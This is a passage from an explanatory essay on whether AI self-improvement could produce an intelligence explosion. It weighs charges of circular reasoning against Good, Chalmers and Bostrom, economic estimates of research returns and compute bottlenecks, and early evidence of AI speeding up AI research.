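| A premise restates the conclusion | "Machines will leave people far behind, because each machine will build one that is further ahead." | A separate reason to believe the premise |
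| A premise lacks support | "A machine that is 10% more intelligent will design a successor that is at least 10% better again." | Measurements |
| No observation could count against the claim | "If there has been no explosion, the machines have not reached the critical point yet." | A statement of what would prove it wrong |

An argument is circular if it puts its conclusion into a definition or restates it as a premise. An argument with an unsupported premise isn't necessarily circular, since the premise may still be true and evidence could establish it. A claim that no observation could count against isn't necessarily circular either, because it may have no argument behind it.

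Chalmers's proportionality thesis is not a circular premise. Someone could accept it and still expect no explosion, perhaps because they think nobody will ever build the first machine, or that each round of design will take a century. They could also come to believe it without any opinion about superintelligence, by watching several generations of AI systems design their successors. The charge of circularity would be fair if a proponent simply asserted that every machine in the sequence will produce a much better one. Given a first machine, applying that assertion repeatedly yields the conclusion, and hardly anyone who doubted the conclusion would accept the assertion.

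### Chiang's comparison with Anselm

The best-known version of the charge is in the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in the *New Yorker* in March 2021. According to the Mac Observer's *The Singularity: Can Computers Make Themselves Smarter?*, Chiang likens the singularity to an ontological argument, which tries to prove that something exists by reasoning about the concept of it.

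The classic example is Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century proof of God's existence. Anselm defined God as a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. He argued that if this being existed only in people's minds, they could conceive of something greater, the same being existing in reality, which would contradict the definition. He concluded that God must exist in reality. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists.

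Chiang also attacks the idea of a self-improving mind more directly. For an explosion to happen, each level of intelligence would have to be enough to reach the next. A person with an IQ of 300, for example, would have to be able to work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350. Chiang sees no reason to think intelligence works this way. If it did, the easiest successes should come at the bottom of the scale, yet people with IQs of 130 or 160 have not found a way to raise someone else's from 70 to 100.

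*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blog post replying to Chiang, objects that steps of 50 IQ points make the process look harder than it is. Getting from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and after that "it's just a matter of iterating 50 times". But fifty repetitions lead to 350 only if the step remains possible every time, which Chiang doubts, so this reply assumes what it needs to prove. The post has a better answer to the evidence that people have failed to raise each other's IQs. Nobody can attach a second brain to their own, whereas engineers can give an AI system more computing power, and this often makes it more capable even though they do not understand the resulting network. The human failure is therefore weak evidence about machines. But the success of extra computing power doesn't show that a smarter machine would be better at finding improvements, because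 people can buy more chips for a machine that contributes nothing to its own design.

Chiang's example of a program that improves itself is a compiler, which translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces faster programs than the old one. They first have to translate it with the old compiler, so the new compiler itself runs slowly. They can then use it to translate its own code, which produces a faster copy. Repeating this step normally produces the same program again, because the compiler applies only the techniques its programmers gave it. Self-improvement therefore stops after one round, until people think of new techniques.

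The compiler example shows that a program can improve itself without starting an explosion. The blog post calls the analogy "quite a good" one, but its reply addresses a separate problem, malicious code that one compiler can secretly pass on to the next. A stronger reply is that an AI system can sometimes invent a new way to speed up programs, which a compiler cannot do. In 2022, an AI system made a small discovery of this kind when it found the more efficient matrix multiplication that Ord mentions. How far such discoveries can go is an open question, and the compiler example does not help to answer it.

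Chiang also imagines an AI program with the ability of an average programmer, running a hundred times faster than normal for a year. He compares this to locking a person in a room for a hundred years with only one programming task, which seems unlikely to produce a genius. In his view, recursive self-improvement happens across a whole civilisation, as people build on each other's discoveries. *Until Its Time Comes*, another reply to the essay, mostly agrees with him on this point. Chollet made a similar objection, as described earlier.

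The comparison works well against a lone program, but a company can run many thousands of copies of an AI system that read each other's results and use everything people have published. Together, they would have much of what Chiang thinks an individual lacks. If he is right that improvement takes a civilisation, the important question is whether AI systems could make up enough of one.

Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, a notice from the University of Notre Dame, quotes Chiang's conclusion that closer scrutiny of the hidden assumptions makes the explosion "less plausible". Chiang is objecting that the premises lack support. The regress, the compiler and the locked room all support this objection, and he accuses others of circular reasoning only in the comparison with Anselm.

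### Which of Good's moves the comparison reaches

Anselm argued from a definition to the existence of the thing defined. Good's definition left open whether his machine would exist, so the comparison is wrong if it means that he defined the machine into existence.

The charge is stronger against his next step, the inference that the machine "could design even better machines". The definition supports this at most in the sense that the machine could design better machines than people could, not machines better than itself. Surpassing everyone at an activity does not make every goal of that activity achievable. A chess player who can beat everyone alive still cannot force a win from a position where correct play leads to a draw. Similarly, a machine could surpass all human designers and still be unable to improve on its own design.

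A reader who relies on Good's definition alone to show that the machine can surpass itself is doing roughly what Anselm did, by including in the concept the thing that needs proof. Some writers do this openly in popular versions of the argument. They describe a superintelligence as able to solve any problem, point out that making itself more intelligent is a problem, and conclude that it will succeed. Someone who doubts that a machine could keep improving itself would not agree that any real machine fits that description.

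Chalmers's version avoids this mistake because it states the missing premise, the proportionality thesis, separately. That thesis could be false of a machine that fits Good's definition, so Chiang's comparison with Anselm does not apply to the most careful version of the argument.

### A factory that makes better factories

Gaunilo's method was to keep the form of an argument and change its subject. Here is Good's argument about factories:

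- An ultraproductive factory is one that far surpasses every existing factory at making every kind of product.
- Factories are products, so an ultraproductive factory could make even better factories.
- There would then unquestionably be a production explosion, leaving today's industry far behind.

The first two lines are no worse than Good's. If someone built such a factory, it would be better than existing factories at making factories. "Even better" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean better than today's factories or better than the ultraproductive factory. The last line assumes that each factory can build one better than itself, that the gains stay large, and that the factories never run short of steel, land or electricity.

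The argument also omits the time that each factory takes to build. Suppose the first factory takes a year to build its successor. If every later factory is 10% faster at building the next one, the construction times will never total more than 11 years, however many factories are built. If better factories are more complicated and each takes 10% longer to build than the last, only 18 will be finished after fifty years. The wording of the argument is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict which will happen.

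The factory argument has some basis, since machine tools make the parts of more precise machine tools, and factories supply the equipment for other factories. Industrial economies have grown enormously as a result of this loop, but usually by a few percent a year, without an explosion. Hardly anyone expects even this much in the case of the superteacher.

The two parodies have the same form as Good's argument but differ in how believable they are, entirely because of what people know about factories and teaching. This shows that the form alone does not establish an explosion, though the conclusion could still be true of machines. A defender can say that an AI system differs from a factory because it can improve without new steel or land and copy its improvements using almost no extra resources. That may well be true, but it is a factual claim about AI that needs evidence.

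### Thorstad on the evidence from Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad has examined that evidence in the most detail. In a working paper circulated in November 2022, Thorstad wrote that the singularity hypothesis rests on "implausible" growth assumptions, but the published version calls them "undersupported". The change matters because an implausible assumption is probably false, while an undersupported one lacks good evidence but may be true. Neither description amounts to a charge of circular reasoning.

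However, Thorstad finds something close to circular reasoning in the paragraph where Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis. He points out that the opening claim, that a 10% increase in ability would bring a larger gain in the next generation, only restates the thesis. All the support for the thesis therefore has to come from the comparison between Turing and an average person.

Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from a favourable point in history. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries or run into shortages. Thorstad grants that returns can be constant or even rising at such an early stage. He doubts that they would stay high through a long series of self-improvements, and an example from the first years of a field is not evidence either way.

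His other objection is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing a computer, so the example does not show that more intelligence brings more design ability. Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, but he would then have to say that a small advantage in design ability let Turing create something with much greater design ability. It is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing's achievement suggests that his advantage was large.

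I. J. Good's successors do not all rely on this example. Bostrom gives several reasons to think that recalcitrance would be low during an explosion. Thorstad sorts them into three groups:

| Thorstad's verdict | Bostrom's suggestion | Thorstad's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but over-read | After the first emulation of a brain, engineers could quickly simplify it and emulate other people's brains | Early gains may come quickly, but Bostrom himself concedes that returns may soon diminish |
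| Plausible but over-read | An AI could absorb far more content, such as the whole Library of Congress | Humanity already has that knowledge, which "has only taken us so far" |
| Plausible but over-read | The AI could run on more or faster hardware | Decades of rapid hardware growth did not bring astronomical gains in intelligence |
| Restates the hope | One clever software insight could lead to superintelligence in a single leap | This is possible, but Bostrom offers no evidence that it is likely |
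| Restates the hope | Once an AI's general reasoning is good enough, it could apply that reasoning to improving itself | The same |
| Misreads history | Capacity might double every 18 months under roughly constant effort | The effort behind hardware gains rose greatly, and intelligence grew more slowly than hardware |

These objections vary in strength. Thorstad's point about the Library of Congress underrates content, because a system that had learned most of the library could connect facts that no one person knows. The AI systems of the 2020s became much more capable partly by training on enormous collections of text. Still, none of them was superintelligent when that training ended, so Thorstad is right that Bostrom's suggestion does not support a sudden explosion.

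He is also right about the single insight and the shift to general reasoning. Both describe ways an explosion could happen, but neither is a reason to expect one. A reader who found them persuasive was probably already sympathetic to the conclusion, so this part of Bostrom's case comes closest to being circular.

The charge that Bostrom misreads history is harsher than his text deserves. In the passage that Thorstad quotes, Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that effort stays roughly constant while capacity doubles every 18 months. He says that this pace would roughly match the historical record, but he never says that the effort behind that record was constant. His supposition still lacks support, and the history of hardware cannot provide it, because Thorstad shows that research effort on computer chips rose steeply.

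### What Thorstad has said since

In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad described two common responses to the paper. Some people sympathise and think there are better reasons to worry about AI. Others retreat to a "weak singularity hypothesis", on which AI will keep improving, but its improvement need not accelerate or make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad called this an entirely different claim and did not want people to "opt out of saying what they said". He said everyone agreed until recently that the singularity hypothesis involved accelerating growth.

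He is right that if proponents weaken the conclusion whenever someone challenges it, no evidence will ever count against them. But he overstates how much agreement there was. He notes in his own paper that Chalmers models the explosion with exponential growth, whose percentage rate stays constant. Someone who defends that version today, with superintelligence still as its endpoint, has not weakened the conclusion.

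Thorstad also acknowledged in the interview that researchers at the AI trends research group Epoch AI and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had built growth models that reach other conclusions, though he said he had received the other two responses more often. These models are the most relevant reply because they try to provide the support he found missing in Chalmers and Bostrom. His next project, the book *Beyond Longtermism*, brings his criticisms together in a wider case against making the distant future the top moral priority.

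Thorstad calls arguments inconclusive in his papers without giving a probability that their conclusions are true. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said this is because he does not think his papers give adequate grounds for one, and because he wants readers to decide for themselves how badly the arguments fare. This is reasonable, but it limits what readers can conclude from his work. Someone who already thought an explosion fairly likely, for reasons that Chalmers and Bostrom never mention, could accept every criticism in the paper and change their mind very little.

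### Belief on faith

The logician Selmer Bringsjord, whose argument from the theory of computation Chalmers answered, made a different accusation in 2012. He and two co-authors argued that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning that they rely on faith. The paper considered beliefs in important, unseen events far away in time, taking most of its examples from the miracles of Christianity. A believer can support such a belief by deducing it from premises that are certain or by citing good observational evidence. Bringsjord and his co-authors found neither kind of support for the singularity, but they did not conclude that it will never happen.

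They argued that Chalmers's premises are uncertain by supposing, as Bringsjord did in his other argument, that human minds exceed any ordinary computer. Mathematics does not rule this out, so the premise that there will be human-level AI is not certain.

That is correct, but Chalmers never claimed certainty, and hardly any forecast about technology could meet that standard. Vernor Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for future technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. He did not mind some of the people involved having a little faith, since entrepreneurs often do, and without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer innovations.

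The complaint about observational evidence was stronger, because in 2012 nobody had measured anything like an AI system's contribution to its own improvement. But it is not a charge of circularity, since a person can believe something on faith without offering any argument for it, circular or otherwise.

### The replies to the charge

Proponents often reply that their argument is conditional. They are describing what would happen if certain things were true, and doubts about those things do not make the argument circular. Suppose an engineer says a valley will flood if the dam breaks, because the reservoir holds enough water to cover it. Someone who doubts the figure for the reservoir has a reason to measure it, but not to call the reasoning circular. The reply is correct, but a conditional argument gives no reason to expect an explosion until someone shows that the conditions hold. Proponents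 who warn that an explosion is coming must therefore show that they do.

In the case of AI, researchers can at least partly measure the disputed premise, using the returns exponent and the generation time that Ord discusses. If AI systems did most of the research at the leading laboratories and the returns exponent stayed well below 1 for several generations, that would be strong evidence against an explosion. A proponent who accepts these measures is therefore making a testable claim, but would lose this defence by responding to such results with the claim that the critical point must lie further ahead.

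Sceptics can beg the question too, by arguing that progress must slow down because each improvement will be harder than the last. This does not follow, because the AI systems doing the research would also be getting better at it. Suppose that each doubling of capability takes 50% more work than the one before, and also doubles the amount of work that AI researchers get through in a year. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 years and the one after that about 0.56. If this continued without limit, all the doublings together would take only four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the times are 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years. Improvements get harder in both cases, but progress slows down only in the second. As Ord argues, real development cycles cannot become infinitely short, but this does not mean that progress must slow down whenever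 improvements get harder.

A sceptic who simply assumes that the work gets harder faster than the researchers improve has assumed that there will be no explosion. Thorstad's main argument avoids this. He offers diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, with evidence from several fields, and asks for an argument strong enough to outweigh them all. But he also writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and to support that he would need to show that the hypothesis is false, not just that the arguments for it are weak.

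Chalmers concedes that he has no "knockdown argument" that machines can reach superintelligence, but argues that he does not need one to justify taking the possibility seriously. He thinks that if there were even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. An argument with an unproven premise can justify that attention, though it would be a poor basis for a confident forecast.

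### Circular versions and unsupported ones

The charge of circularity succeeds against only some versions of the argument. It succeeds against versions that describe a superintelligence as able to solve any problem and then conclude that it can improve itself without limit. It also succeeds against the short version in which someone is smart enough to make himself smarter, and then smarter again, if the only reason to expect the second improvement is that he managed the first. The blog post's fifty steps from an IQ of 300 to 350 have the same fault.

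Good's passage lacks a premise it needs. He wrote "unquestionably" instead of explaining why a machine that designs better than people could also improve on itself, and why its successors could continue. The passage becomes circular only if a reader uses the definition as the missing premise. Using the proportionality thesis instead gives Chalmers's argument, which is valid and not circular. But Chalmers offers almost no evidence for the thesis in his paper, where one sentence restates it and the next gives a single doubtful example. Bostrom's equation is not circular either, because he presents its assumptions as suppositions, but some of his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance merely repeat the hope that progress will be easy.

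The models economists have adapted to AI are the furthest from circular, because a person can estimate how much extra researchers help, and how quickly ideas get harder to find, without first taking a view on superintelligence.

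## Diminishing returns and the need for computing power

Better AI speeds up research, but every discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. An explosion requires the speedup to outweigh the growing difficulty over a long stretch of progress. Economists have measured how quickly discoveries get harder in several older industries. They have only rough estimates for AI, and most of these are compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown.

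### How quickly the easy ideas run out

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. His main example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who reported in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. The decline was steeper in medicine, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In farming, rich countries raised their research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%.

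Thorstad grants that research productivity has declined partly because people now have to learn more before they can contribute, and that AI systems would have an advantage here because machines are very good at storing knowledge. But he argues that the underlying difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI systems would face it too, and that even a small decline becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

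That seems right, but his figure for chips doesn't count against an explosion as it appears to, because the fall in research productivity has to be weighed against the progress made over the same period. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors about three million-fold. The industry therefore got more than 21 doublings of output from about four doublings of research effort, or roughly five for each one. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the supply of chip designers, which is an unrealistic assumption, progress would have accelerated sharply.

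Economists make this comparison by dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. For chips, the ratio is about 5. For AI, the output is usually software efficiency, and the ratio is *λ*/*β* from the growth equations. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1.

### Estimates for AI software

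Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared several ways of estimating the ratio. The simplest just divides one growth rate by the other. The more elaborate ones treat progress as a partly random process that can jump, as it did in 2020 when the developers of the chess program Stockfish added a neural network. For Stockfish between 2013 and 2024, the estimate was about 0.83, a little below the threshold. Their 90% ranges for other kinds of software were very wide:

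| Field | 90% range for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1, and that field is some way from the training of neural networks.

Better statistics would not help much, because the data are poor. An estimate of the ratio for chess depends on whether research effort includes only the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and so gives a lower ratio. Counting people also leaves out the growing computing power they use for experiments, and credits them with progress that came partly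 from that computing power. Erdil and colleagues found that the data often could not even rule out a model in which research effort has no effect on progress.

The most cited case for an explosion, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), makes the same kind of comparison, between the improvement of AI software and the growth in the number of human researchers in the field. According to Forethought, which published the paper, Eth and Davidson found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts the ratio above 1. In their model, the first AI systems able to do all of AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, on the same computers.

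Ho and Whitfill (2025) were more cautious in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In all three, much of the probability lay above 1, but the range also included values below 1. They thought an explosion was hard to rule out, but they also thought the measures of inputs and outputs were too imperfect to take the estimates at face value.

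These papers partly use the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, one of Erdil's co-authors, and others.

### The loop as it stood in 2026

All these estimates describe a future in which AI does the whole job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or computers. Their condition, published in September 2026, multiplies three quantities:

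return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

The return to research is the same ratio as before, except that research effort now includes computing power as well as people. They put it at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. For the last factor, they measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes this factor about 6.5 (4.5 ÷ ln 2). Nobody has properly measured the middle factor, which is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle one must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or a productivity gain of about 15% per point.

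They then made a rough check. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

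This calculation is useful because it gives a number to track, but the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent figure could be quite different. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, it rose by about 6% per point in the early period and about 19% per point in the recent one, which is above the threshold.

The return to research is no firmer. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast software efficiency has grown, some for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and some for the whole process. Putting these into their formula, with research inputs still tripling every year, gives:

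| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where it applies | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining, their main estimate | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | Whole process | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | Whole process, February 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

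On the highest estimate, the 9% would already be enough. Research inputs may have started growing faster too, which would raise the requirement again. The estimates vary so widely that "not yet" is only a reasonable guess about 2026.

### When one part of the work stays slow

A high return to research is not enough if some part of the work cannot be sped up. Suppose that a project takes ten days, nine spent thinking and programming and one spent waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI makes the nine days' work instantaneous, the project still takes a day, so it runs only ten times faster. Thorstad credits this argument to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and applies it to algorithms, which cannot run faster than their slowest part allows. The gains also diminish as AI gets faster. Making the thinking and programming a hundred times faster speeds up the project 9.2 times, and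 making them instantaneous adds only another 9%.

A tenfold speed-up would still transform AI research, but it would happen only once, and an explosion needs continuing gains. To go from ten times faster to a hundred, researchers would have to cut the waiting time from a day to a tenth of a day.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same effect inside an AI system. If the system's running cost is the sum of the costs of two processes and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency rises quickly and then stalls, because the other process accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. Some parts of the system are also close to their limits. For example, low-level code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double that performance.

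The argument's weak point is the assumption that the slow tenth is fixed. A researcher facing a day's wait could use the time to work out whether a smaller experiment would do. The severity of the bottleneck depends on how well extra thinking can replace computing power.

### Substitutes or complements?

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas and electricity can in heating a house. They are complements if one is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If it is 0, firms must use them in fixed proportions.

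The difference is enormous once one input becomes very plentiful. In the standard equation, if researchers and computing power start out equally important and computing power stays fixed, total research effort grows as follows:

| Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with a million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | About 250,000 times |
| 1 (borderline) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
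| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed how an explosion driven by software alone depends on whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, the question is again whether returns are above the threshold. If they are complements, research effort hits a ceiling, and there is no explosion unless each advance makes the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

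To find out which case holds, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing power from the cost of renting chips. Computing power became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, so how the companies changed their spending should show how easily they can substitute one for the other.

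Their first version treats any unit of computing power as equally useful for research. As computing power became cheaper relative to labor, companies increased the amount they used per employee proportionally more than its relative price fell. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes computing power and labor strong substitutes.

In the second version, researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, so computing power is measured by the number of such tests a company can afford. The price of computing power fell, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier test rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these tests, which suggests that extra researchers couldn't easily replace them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and tests was −0.10. The model doesn't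 allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra tests.

The two results therefore come from the same spending records but differ in what they assume researchers need to buy. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. They have better data for the first version, but if that version were right, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. The first result also depends on how they price computing power. One alternative method gives 0.89, which slightly favors complements but is too close to 1 to rule out substitutes.

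The second result has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier tests in each year, so the data can't show how companies behave when that number changes. They admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The one-third figure came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, but Epoch AI's ratio of research to training is 27 times the assumed one. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

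### A million researchers at once

Computing power may not be the only limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026), Trammell questions an assumption behind all the growth models, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. He gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity cannot be doubled in the next ten minutes, however many engineers join the team. The engineers have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others. Researchers working at the same time may also have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

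The ceiling can rise as people invent better ways to divide up work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If it rises as quickly as the supply of researchers, the earlier models hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion comes later, or growth settles at a faster but steady rate. In Trammell's model, a historical estimate of the ratio below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion from software alone, but an estimate above 1 no longer establishes one. Trammell nevertheless thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and that the usual evidence leaves its timing especially uncertain.

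### Benthall on prediction and data

Sebastian Benthall, an information scientist at Berkeley, had earlier argued for a limit that no amount of thinking could remove. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from the claim that becoming more intelligent in any field involves predicting it better. An ideal predictor begins with a prior, meaning how likely it considers each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates it as data come in. It can improve in four ways:

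- It can calculate the update more accurately, until the calculation is perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with a better prior. But the prior is by definition whatever the system did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way of choosing a better one.
- It can get better data, which has no obvious limit but requires contact with the outside world.

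Benthall concludes that a system cannot keep improving its predictions by rewriting itself. It needs faster hardware and better data, and if these get harder to obtain, growth will slow. He does not regard the argument as decisive.

This argument works well against a program that improves by thought alone, much as Chollet's objection does. It does little to show how far away the limits are, since a system might become thousands of times faster before reaching the limit of its hardware. The point about priors is also less damaging than it sounds, because engineers can try many designs on the same data and keep the ones that learn best. AI research is also unusual because much of its data comes from running programs, as when AlphaGo Zero generated its own games. In such work, a shortage of data is largely a shortage of computing power. This is less true of skills such as running a hospital,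 where somebody has to observe what happens to the patients.

### Smaller experiments, better choices and new chips

Proponents answer the computing bottleneck partly by saying that researchers can run smaller experiments. If they can predict how a full-sized model will behave from one a thousandth of the size, the computers that would train one full-sized model can run a thousand tests. Whitfill and Wu included this in their second version and found that a fixed saving, however large, makes no difference to whether an explosion occurs, because it raises the ceiling only once. To keep raising it, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Small tests may also mislead them. In the table above, efficiency grows faster for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements hardly show up at small scale.

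Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep speeding up on the same computers. This helps if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same difficulty, but not if they always have to test near the frontier. A better algorithm improves the largest models in the same proportion as the tests, so the computers can still run only as many near-frontier tests as before.

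AI researchers might also choose their experiments better. Whitfill and Wu mention this as the main way thinking could replace computing power, and Trammell expects that AI systems could develop good research judgement much faster than people do. The possible gain depends on how many experiments are wasted now. If one in ten is currently useful, perfect judgement would yield at most ten times as many useful experiments from the same computing power.

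The remaining answer is to have AI design and build more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for improving chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, but even a group known for taking the software explosion seriously considers the software loop the least likely of the three to do so.

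The loops can also strengthen each other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research in which progress in one raises productivity in the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops are strong enough together, even if no single loop is. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a finite-time singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but people worried about bottlenecks doubt that it will.

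Better chips take time to produce, however. Thorstad points out that they require mines, factories and power supplies, and that the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests. AI-designed chips are therefore a good reply to the claim that progress must stall for lack of computing power, but a much weaker reply to doubts that progress will be sudden.

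### What outsiders cannot measure

A few companies hold most of the figures that could narrow these disputes. Outsiders have little reliable information on how much computing power went into models released since 2024, so they cannot tell how fast software efficiency is growing now. Published headcounts mix researchers with sales staff. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI systems that do research.

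Cunningham and colleagues found no spending figures for the last of these. But OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share is unknown, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly matter, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would make AI labour one of its largest research costs.

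Experiments could replace some of the guesswork. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents start to repeat each other's work. A company could also give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, researchers and computing power are complements, and a software explosion would need more computers.

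## What has been observed of AI improving AI

AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones, so researchers can look for the feedback loop directly instead of inferring it from chips, chess or farming. But "AI is improving AI" can describe anything from a chatbot that fixes an engineer's bug to a series of machines that each design a better successor. These claims can be ranked from weakest to strongest.

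| Level | What has to happen | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | AI makes human researchers faster | Strong |
| Whole tasks | AI carries out a research task from start to finish | Strong where a computer can check the result, weak for open-ended projects |
| A better successor | AI's work makes the next system better at AI research | Fairly good, though much of it is secret |
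| Compounding | Each successor contributes more to the one after it, over several generations | Suggestive |
| Acceleration | Compounding makes progress speed up repeatedly, without faster growth in people or computers | Nothing that rules out a one-off jump |

An intelligence explosion needs all five levels. People on both sides often treat evidence about one level as if it settled another. If AI writes most of a company's code, that shows AI is assisting the company's programmers, but very little else. An AI system that fails at an open-ended project may still be speeding up the people who build its successor.

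### Faster researchers

In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is mainly of historical interest. The programmers' misjudgment still matters, because companies rely heavily on their own staff's estimates of how much AI helps.

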